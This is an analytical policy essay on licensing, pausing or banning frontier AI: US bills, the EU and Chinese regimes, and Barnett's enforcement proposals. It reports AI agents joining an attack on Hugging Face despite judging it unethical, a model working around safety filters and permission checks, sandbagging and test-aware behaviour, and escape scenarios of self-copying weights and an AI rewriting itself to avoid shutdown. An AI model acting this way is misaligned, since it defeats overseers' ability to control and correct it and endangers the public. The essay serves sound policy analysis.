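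American law offers two standards for judging a license application. A nuclear plant must give the public adequate protection, and regulators may not consider cost when they decide what is adequate. For a drug, the FDA weighs benefits against risks, so it can approve a cancer drug with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. The choice of standard could decide whether Model H gets a license. If officials expect it to bring $200 billion in benefits and see a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $100 billion. The model would then pass a benefit-risk test but almost certainly fail an adequate-protection test.

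Instead of refusing outright, officials could approve Model H for vetted customers only, much as Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1, while the developer improves the safeguards and applies again.

After release, the developer reports incidents, serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and repeats the tests when better tools for the model appear. It can expect a fine for reporting late and could lose its license for hiding a known danger.

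Model H will also change, and requiring a new application for every update would be unworkable. Nuclear operators may alter a plant without prior approval if the change would raise the risk of an accident no more than minimally. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can approve a plan of future changes along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application. Model H's license could likewise let the developer fix a jailbreak immediately, but require approval before it adds a tool that lets the model work unsupervised for days. If officials refuse a change, the approved version stays on sale.

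Before withdrawing a license, officials would normally notify the developer and hear its reply and its plan for repairs. In an emergency, they could suspend the license first and hold the hearing afterwards, as the US health secretary can with a drug that poses an imminent hazard. A withdrawal or suspension has to cover internal use as well as use by customers, since the developer would still have the weights. Officials should treat an application to publish the weights as a request for a permanent license.

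### Where the comparison fails

Drug regulators have an agreed way to test whether a medicine works, which is to give it to randomly chosen patients and compare their results with those of patients who did not receive it. AI has no agreed test of safety, partly because rare failures are hard to rule out. Suppose testers send Model H n dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance equal to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, which is the highest failure rate still plausible after the tests. After 3,000 clean tests, the model might still fail once in 1,000 requests. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, and even then the model could fail up to about a thousand times in a billion such requests.

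Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that future requests will resemble the tests. Attackers search for requests that work, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

Aircraft engineers also have to rule out very rare failures. US guidance allows a failure that would destroy an airliner no more than about once in a billion flight hours, which is too rare to verify with test flights. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of parts and from evidence that backups fail independently. No one can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and two safeguards trained on similar data may well miss the same attack.

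Changes made after the main safety analysis cause problems even in industries where the methods of analysis are mature. Boeing made the flight-control software of the 737 MAX more powerful late in development without updating the assessment it had given regulators. The regulators certified the aircraft in 2017, and two crashes linked to that software killed 346 people. An AI developer may change its product every few weeks, and customers also change it when they connect it to their own tools.

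The comparison with drugs is weakest on timing, because a model can do damage before it is released, as the Hugging Face attack showed, while an unsold drug harms no patients. A better precedent is the license that US laboratories need simply to possess certain radioactive materials.

### S. 2938

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would require developers to comply with a federal testing program before releasing covered AI systems. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of covered systems would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and weights. The program would include classified tests, blind evaluations and attacks at least as strong as real-world jailbreaks. Anyone who released a covered system without complying, even as a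 free download, would owe at least $1 million a day.

On this account, developers must take part in the tests but need not pass them. If Model H did badly, its developer could apparently release it anyway. The bill is therefore closer to compulsory testing than to licensing. However, the department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for a permanent system, with recommendations on standards or licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

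The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, which would ruin a small developer but not a company with tens of billions in revenue. The Energy Department could also hold the weights of every covered model, which would make it a prime target for spies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that any change to the definition of covered systems would need a joint resolution of Congress. Joint resolutions normally need the president's signature too.

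### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four colleagues. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of the broader Great American AI Act project. It would license private examiners, called independent verification organizations, but not AI models. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the company:

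- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to, publishes a report on each new model it deploys and tells the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, also publishes a safety framework that meets federal minimums and pays for a yearly audit.
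- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, also has to retain a licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Model H would need no permission for training, internal use or release. The developer would decide whether to proceed under its own framework, and the verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the bill adopts the more permissive drug standard. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

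The government could step in only when such a risk was present or impending. A verifier that found one would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

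The bill is a much better instrument than the letter Anthropic received in June. It covers development and internal use, so it would also have allowed the government to stop OpenAI's tests in July, if officials had first found a risk on the scale it requires. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after the July incident.

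The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent a repeat of the June letter, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain Anthropic's models, and a future secretary could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

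The company tiers leave a larger gap. A developer moves up a tier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending test. A privately funded laboratory that spent $10 billion on Model H and used it only for its own research would have almost no revenue, so it would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a published framework, an audit or a verifier. Officials also could not lower the bill's thresholds, only raise them, so they could not extend coverage as developers learned to get the same abilities from less compute.

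LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If that bill and S. 2938 do not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Plans from the fall of 2026

By September, Senate negotiators were considering giving the federal government power to block unsafe models and imposing a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Two days after that report, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders, asking that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards and that states remain free to add stricter rules.

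The House plan released on November 19 is closer to the coalition's view on state laws. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and outside checks on developers' work. It would also give the government "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the plan a floor for state laws, whereas the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors announced no licensing requirement for models and were still seeking advice on the bill's wording.

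*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) addresses the missing standard more fully. It proposes that federal agencies and the national laboratories define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Agencies would have six months to publish the levels. Hazard levels would suit licensing well because an official could refuse an application that lacked a particular safeguard without having to decide whether the model was "safe". However, a developer may learn Model H's level only after training it, whereas biologists usually know in advance which organism they will handle.

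### Amodei's outline and the waiting period

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would apply earlier in development than either November plan in Congress or the FRONTIER Act's routine duties. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would run mandatory tests. The proposal's central power would let the government block releases and internal training or use that "present an unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Decisions would follow a defined administrative process to prevent secret and arbitrary judgments.

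This is a veto rather than quite a license, because the developer of Model H could go ahead unless the government objected. Officials would have to act to stop the developer, though mandatory tests would give them evidence to act on. The proposal does not specify how much risk is unacceptable or how soon the government must decide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to.

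The most unusual element is a mandatory wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, between training a significantly more capable model and using it to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times connects the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could therefore lose most of its lead, but a law would make its American rivals wait too.

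The wait would probably slow progress less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting adds about 2.6 days of delay with the 14-day wait and 2.1 with the 60-day wait. Even if the ratio fell no further, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of nearly six months. These figures depend on a contested model of how AI research speeds up, but the point about researchers using the previous model is sound. A better argument for a waiting period than the total delay is that it gives testers time to examine Model H before it influences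 its successor.

### Europe and China

The European Union does not require a license for general-purpose models, but the European Commission has stronger powers over them than any US agency has by statute. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Model H could therefore go on sale in Europe without the Commission's approval, and the Commission would have to justify removing it.

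China controls entry to the market. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration. Registration works as a license in practice, because officials can refuse to accept a filing. The technical document they issued in 2024 set a pass mark, calling for a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. A pass mark is possible because the assessment mostly concerns what a model says, including on politics, and much less what it can do. The measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a Chinese laboratory could run a human-level model internally for a year without registering it.

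| Plan or law | Permission to train | Permission to use internally | Permission to release | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | No | No | Only for developers that comply with federal testing | Fines for noncompliance, but no automatic bar on a model that tests badly |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | No | Commerce can suspend development, internal use or release |
| Amodei's outline | No, but a risk assessment | No, but a risk assessment | No, but mandatory tests | Government can block training, internal use or release |
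| EU AI Act | No, but notification | No | No | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| China's 2023 measures | No | No | Yes, for public services | Regulators can refuse registration or suspend the service |

None of the five requires permission to train a model. The Sanders–Casar bill does provide for permits, but as part of a wider halt to development. Outside that bill, the American debate is mostly about who can stop a model, on what evidence, and for how long.

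### Objections to licensing

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that suit it. Licenses can entrench large firms. If an application cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion project and 40% to that of a $50 million one. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replies in a statement on Capitol Releases that the bill applies only to the handful of companies with the most powerful models, not to startups. His reply holds as long as only rich companies can build such models. If distillation lets a small firm build something equally dangerous, lawmakers will have to either leave that model unregulated or burden small firms. Simpler procedures and public funding for tests could reduce that burden but not eliminate it.

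Another objection is that officials lack the expertise to judge a frontier model. The government can hire some capable people, such as the testers who examined Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6, but perhaps not enough to follow every training run. The FRONTIER Act would address this by using private verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) argues that they would compete on speed, competence and price, and that the threat of losing their licenses would keep them rigorous. But developers may also favor a verifier that is easy to satisfy. To guard against this, the Act would require Commerce to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Commerce would also have to find every element of a verifier's testing plan adequate before licensing it. Officials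 who can't evaluate a model will struggle to judge such a plan, so the government needs its own experts under either system.

People may also take approval as a guarantee of safety, which nobody can give. Customers might take fewer precautions with a licensed model, and its developer might cite the license in court after an accident. The law could limit both effects by requiring the license to list the uses and dangers that officials examined and to expire after a year. The statute should also specify whether approval protects the developer from lawsuits, because the Supreme Court has ruled differently for medical devices and drugs. In 2008 it held that the FDA's full approval of a device blocks many claims under state law, but in 2009 it let a patient's claim over a drug's warning label proceed even though the FDA had approved the label. Allowing such claims is safer for AI, since developers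 will usually know more about their models than the officials who approve them.

Some critics reject any "FDA for AI", a phrase that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, used in 2026 before the administration backed away from it. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* warns against licensing models before release and points out that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching. A regulator that waited for a flawless model would never approve one. But the article describes the June order against Anthropic as far worse, and calls for Congress to pass a statute with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control, which roughly describes the FRONTIER Act.

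These critics and the supporters of licensing disagree mainly about who should bear the burden while a model's safety is in doubt. A license makes the developer wait until officials are satisfied, whereas a power to suspend leaves the public exposed until officials have a case. The critics are probably right about most models that run on a company's own servers, because the developer can fix them or switch them off within hours. Their argument is much weaker where a later order can't undo the harm, as with publishing the weights of a human-level model and perhaps with letting such a model work on its successor with little supervision. A license required only for those two steps would cover the decisions that are hardest to reverse without affecting most AI products.

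## Bans and pauses on development

People who want to ban superintelligence rather than license it think that no developer should get approval to build it, at least for now, because none could show that such a system would stay under human control. The Sanders–Casar bill would enact such a ban in the United States. It would also pause work on weaker systems and license them afterwards.

### What a ban or a pause stops

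Unlike a ban, a pause has a built-in end, but the two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because Congress can repeal a ban and a pause can last much longer than expected. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was to last until officials had a policy for reviewing such experiments, which took more than three years.

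Lawmakers also have to choose between banning the building of a system and banning its release. For most products, such as toys, a ban on release is enough because they endanger the public only after they leave the factory. That is not enough for weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war but not their development, and several countries went on to develop them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned development too. Human-level AI is closer to weapons in this respect because a model can do harm without being released. The OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, had no customers. A ban on building would cover such a model, but it is harder to enforce because officials have to find projects that may leave no public trace.

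A pause can also apply to a resource developers need. Sanders's March bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt data center construction until Congress passes safeguards. Building sites are easy to spot, so this kind of pause is fairly simple to enforce. But developers could keep training models in existing data centers, and better methods would get more out of those centers each year.

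### The 2025 statement and the 2026 letter

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson.

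The prohibition has conditions for ending it, so it is technically a pause, though perhaps a very long one. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, or whether a poll would be enough to show public support.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of producing their successors. They asked for the means to slow down, which is a much smaller demand than a prohibition. Someone who hopes to build superintelligence in ten years could sign the letter in good conscience, but not a call for prohibition.

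The letter and the statement also have different targets. The letter's signers would be concerned about a company that used AI to automate its research, even if it aimed for a system well short of superintelligence, but the statement's prohibition would not cover it. The prohibition would cover a company that approached superintelligence slowly with human researchers, though this would not concern the letter's signers.

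### How the Sanders–Casar bill would work

Suppose the House version of the bill, H.R. 10538, becomes law while a developer is halfway through training Model H, the hypothetical human-level model. If the training run has passed 10²⁵ operations, the developer has to stop it immediately.

According to Stan, the pause lasts until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has a full staff and has set clear rules. That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main rule on mortgage lending standards in January 2013. The president would also have a lot of influence over when the pause ends, because the president would choose the department's head. A president could shorten the pause by filling posts quickly and accepting weak rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty. Congress could limit both tactics by setting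 a deadline for ending the pause and minimum requirements for the rules.

The pause would also need an exception for repairs. Developers often fix a jailbreak by training the model further, so a pause that barred all training would leave known vulnerabilities unfixed until it ended.

Once the rules are in place, the developer of Model H needs a company license, called a charter, from the department. According to Roll Call, it must also submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing the model to the public. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of the department could change the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology develops and would have complete access to developers' facilities. An adjustable threshold deals with the problem of cheaper training, but a company might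 later need permission for a project that was legal when it began.

If tests showed that Model H exceeded people in most domains, the developer could not get approval. Building or deploying such a system would be permanently illegal, and the department would supervise Model H's destruction. A developer with a charter and an approved plan could still end up with such a system, because nobody can tell before training exactly what a model will be able to do. The law should therefore treat a developer that stops and reports such a result very differently from one that conceals it.

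Individuals who break the prohibition or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Wilkins reports that employees could also be banned from the industry for ten years. For companies, the sponsors propose the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution.

Dissolution is a severe deterrent, but a court can't easily reverse it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction for obstructing justice in the Enron case. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost all of the firm's roughly 28,000 American employees had gone. Dissolving an AI company would also put its assets up for sale, and the most valuable might be the weights of the prohibited model, so the government would have to take custody of the weights first.

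Finally, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls to prevent its development abroad. The new department would have to work on this with the State Department, though any agreement would depend on other countries being willing to join.

### Supporters, critics and the new Congress

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. Some people who work on AI systems support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems, told the sponsors that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely well or extremely badly. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path,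 according to Cappelletti. Their views show that some people who understand the technology are concerned about losing control of it, but a few signatures are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes the ban. It has long argued that regulators should generally wait for evidence of harm before they restrict a new technology. That rule is sensible when people can repair the harm afterwards, so the foundation's dispute with the ban's sponsors is largely about whether people could repair the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

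The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, takes a middle position. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but called for a more measured approach and did not endorse the bill. After the elections, he urged Democrats to pass narrower measures, the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

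The bill had almost no chance in September because Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and plan a wave of AI legislation when they take over in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the agenda on the first day, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is also promoting the bill. Wilkins doubts whether moderate Democrats will back it.

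Even with their votes, the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress and would probably need 60 votes to pass it in the Senate. President Trump promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Giella suggests that Trump may have to compromise on AI, where the two parties agree more than usual, but a compromise is more likely to include incident reporting than prison terms and a halt to training. The full bill will probably not become law before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Parts of it, such as the duty to submit plans, could pass sooner in other bills.

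### The argument for a ban

The case for a ban depends on four claims:

1. Developers cannot reliably control AI at or above human level.
2. Losing control of such a system could be irreversible.
3. Testing cannot yet certify such a system as safe.
4. Governments can enforce a ban well enough to reduce the danger.

If all four claims are true, they make a strong case for stopping now, but not for a permanent prohibition, because developers might learn to control such systems and testers might learn to certify them. The argument therefore supports the 2025 statement, which sets conditions for ending the prohibition, better than it supports the bill. Congress could repeal the ban once the science is ready, as the bill's sponsors might reply, but repeal would take a majority in both chambers and a president's signature, and some technologies have waited decades for approvals that were easier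 to get.

### Whether developers can control human-level AI

Much of the evidence that control is unreliable comes from the companies. In July, some of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they had described it as unethical in their own reasoning. There is also reason to expect control to get harder as systems become more capable. A supervisor can check a weaker system's work by redoing some of it, but a reviewer who could not have written a program may miss a flaw that the system put there on purpose.

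Opponents of a ban point out that the incidents of 2026 happened in tests with reduced safeguards, faulty isolation or both. People use the same companies' products every day without similar incidents. Developers also have new ways to control AI systems, including using other AI systems to monitor them.

Ordinary use is a weak guide to reliability, though, because the number of actions is so large. Anthropic found its model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, a system that produced 10 million outputs a day could have up to 1,000 such cases daily. Nearly all of them might be trivial, but a single serious one could cause great harm if a human-level system had access to important networks. Monitoring by other AI systems helps if the monitors make different mistakes, which is doubtful when developers train them in similar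 ways.

The claim is well supported for current methods. But it does not justify every part of the bill, which would also ban a system that exceeded human abilities and stayed reliably under control.

### Whether a loss of control could be irreversible

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper published in August, gives the fullest account of why governments might be unable to recover. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to developing superintelligence.

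Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in a little over two hours. Ordinary training also leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved snapshots. If a future system could find its own computing power and copy itself to new servers, shutting it down might be extraordinarily difficult. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet, and argues that even these might fail.

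An escaped copy of an AI system is not yet a catastrophe, because it needs chips and electricity that somebody has to pay for, and defenders can look for it. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and security researchers largely stopped it within days. Barnett accepts that a self-copying system might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. But a human-level system might rewrite itself when a researcher found its off switch, which WannaCry could not do. The claim is only that the loss could be irreversible, which is hard to deny.

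How much a small chance of permanent disaster should count is a harder matter. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 5% chance of disaster, and that ten years of safety research would cut this to 3%. Waiting then saves 2% of everything a disaster would destroy, at a cost of ten years of the system's benefits. If V is the value of everything at stake and B is one year's benefits, waiting is worthwhile when

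0.02 × V > 10 × B

or when V is more than 500 times B. Someone who cares equally about all future generations will accept that easily. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year values all the years to come at about 33 times one year, and so would refuse to wait unless the benefits of superintelligence were small compared with everything else people have to lose. Both would refuse if the ten years brought no progress on safety. A pause is therefore worth little unless somebody uses the time.

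### Whether testing could certify a system as safe

No practical number of tests can rule out rare failures, and a model may deliberately underperform. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that nobody knows how to infer a model's risk from their results. Governments might not learn that a system had crossed a dangerous threshold until after it had done so, so Barnett recommends acting early.

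A ban could make this problem permanent. Researchers learn to test a kind of system partly by having one to test, so if nobody may build a human-level system, the evidence needed to lift the ban might never exist. Supporters can answer, with some justification, that much useful work is possible on existing models, which Barnett would leave in operation. But Anthropic's checks did not reveal in advance how badly Mythos 5 would behave, and methods that work on today's models could fail in the same way on their successors.

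A ban on superintelligence might work better if it allowed a small number of supervised experiments once researchers had good evidence from weaker systems. Governments have a similar exception for smallpox, allowing only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep and study the live virus. The Sanders–Casar prohibition covers every "person or entity" and has no obvious exception for such experiments.

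### Finding the chips

Barnett's plan for enforcement builds on a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) at the same institute. Countries would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs between 10²² and that limit. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a registered facility. Barnett leaves the number for the training limit open but keeps the main elements:

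- Owners move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers.
- Devices on or near the chips check that nobody is using them for prohibited training.
- Officials track new chips from the factory, so that they go only to monitored sites.
- Governments restrict research that would make the training limit ineffective.
- Countries verify one another's compliance.

People could keep using existing models, but the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations is a twentieth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. A company could therefore keep selling access to a model much stronger than GPT-4 but could not legally train GPT-4 again.

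The choice of limit strongly affects how easily inspectors could find a violation. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. It uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Size of run | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Power | Equivalent in American homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations (S. 2938) | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 34,000 |
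| 10²⁵ operations (Sanders–Casar pause) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 3,400 |
| 10²⁴ operations (Scher and colleagues) | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 340 |

A site that draws as much power as a small city is hard to hide from satellites and the electricity company. But a 4-megawatt site looks like many ordinary data centers, and a 0.4-megawatt site could fit in an office building. Newer chips are several times faster than the H100, so fewer of them can supply the same computing power. The draft treaty tracks chips rather than buildings because small sites are hard to identify.

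Tracking AI chips is feasible for now because a few factories make almost all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centers. Barnett thinks it would be much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. Some have gone to smugglers, and governments may not want to declare those at military sites. A country that expected a ban might also stockpile chips.

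A ban would still delay a determined violator who had hidden some chips. With 1,000 smuggled H100s, a secret project would need about eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, the project could finish in about three years by waiting two years before starting. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how fast the computation needed for training falls.

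### Cheaper training

Estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of ability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60, according to Barnett. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after about two years at the slow rate, or less than seven months at the fast rate.

A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, can do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. It would need five years to reach the treaty's training limit, so the registration threshold and the training limit are reasonably consistent today. But if training efficiency improves at the slow rate, in less than six years a one-year run on such a cluster could train a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations. At the fast rate, this would be possible in about 18 months. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites. Five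 unregistered clusters could together reach the limit in a year if the links between them slowed training only slightly.

Governments can respond by lowering the limits on compute, but then they have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, including those of universities and ordinary businesses. If a single gaming computer could train a dangerous model, no limit would work. Barnett therefore thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some restrictions on research. Officials might track and regularly interview the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and it would fail if the researchers moved abroad or AI systems could do the research without them.

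This last possibility raises doubts about one of the paper's main assumptions, that existing models are not "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett would let people keep running them for that reason, but the category includes models able to substantially help develop dangerous successors. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with most of Anthropic's recent speedup. If that is substantial help, some existing models may already belong in the category, and controlling only training would be too weak. Governments would then have to monitor what people do with finished models, which Barnett considers far harder.

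### Open-weight models and destruction

A ban has little effect on weights that are already public. The draft treaty would also miss some people who run them, because 13 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a one-terabyte model and fall below the registration threshold. This gap would be acceptable only if such models were harmless, so governments would have to prevent the release of dangerous ones.

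Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away governments' option to restrain AI and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse: finding more efficient training methods, finding new approaches to AI, creating a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing one that can operate autonomously. All five involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. These are one researcher's judgments, and the line between "difficult" and "almost impossible" is not sharp. Still, the list suggests that a government with limited time should worry more about model weights and methods than about the total number of chips.

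Copying also complicates the Sanders–Casar plan to destroy prohibited systems. Officials with access to a company's servers could wipe every copy they knew of, and the threat of prison would discourage employees from keeping another. But no one yet knows how to prove to a foreign government that no copy survives, because the weights fit on a drive smaller than a paperback. Even physical materials are hard to account for. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington, decades after every country was supposed to have destroyed its stocks or handed them over.

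Barnett's immediate recommendations are more modest than a ban. Chip makers would build in a tamper-resistant device that reports a chip's location and disables the chip if the location isn't reported. Small customers would rent computing power from large data centers instead of buying chips. Exporting countries would keep chipmaking equipment away from places unlikely to accept inspections. These measures don't stop anyone from developing AI, so a government could adopt them without accepting the argument for a ban. However, a device that can disable a chip remotely would be a tempting target for hackers, and buyers may not trust a government that controls it.

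### A ban in one country and a joint ban

An American ban would cover the companies with the strongest models and most of the world's AI chips, so it would probably slow progress for a while even if no other country joined. But researchers and money can move abroad, and developers elsewhere would keep working. Over time, the leading systems would come from countries where American officials had no power over them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

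The strength of this objection depends on whether anyone can control superintelligence. A country that stopped alone would give its rival a great advantage if the rival could control what it built. If no one could control it, getting there first would have no benefit, because the winner would be harmed along with everyone else. A rival's project would still be dangerous, but the sensible response would be to stop it, by agreement or by pressure, rather than to overtake it. People who cite China as a reason to reject a ban usually assume that the United States could control what it built.

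President Trump seems to make that assumption. Roll Call reports that he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. By then he was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Later that week President Xi Jinping came to Washington for a state visit, and AI safety was expected to be a central subject of the talks. Sanders urged the two presidents to agree on a ban and compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Representative Ro Khanna asked only for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal earlier in the month. By early December, no government had enacted a ban on superintelligence.

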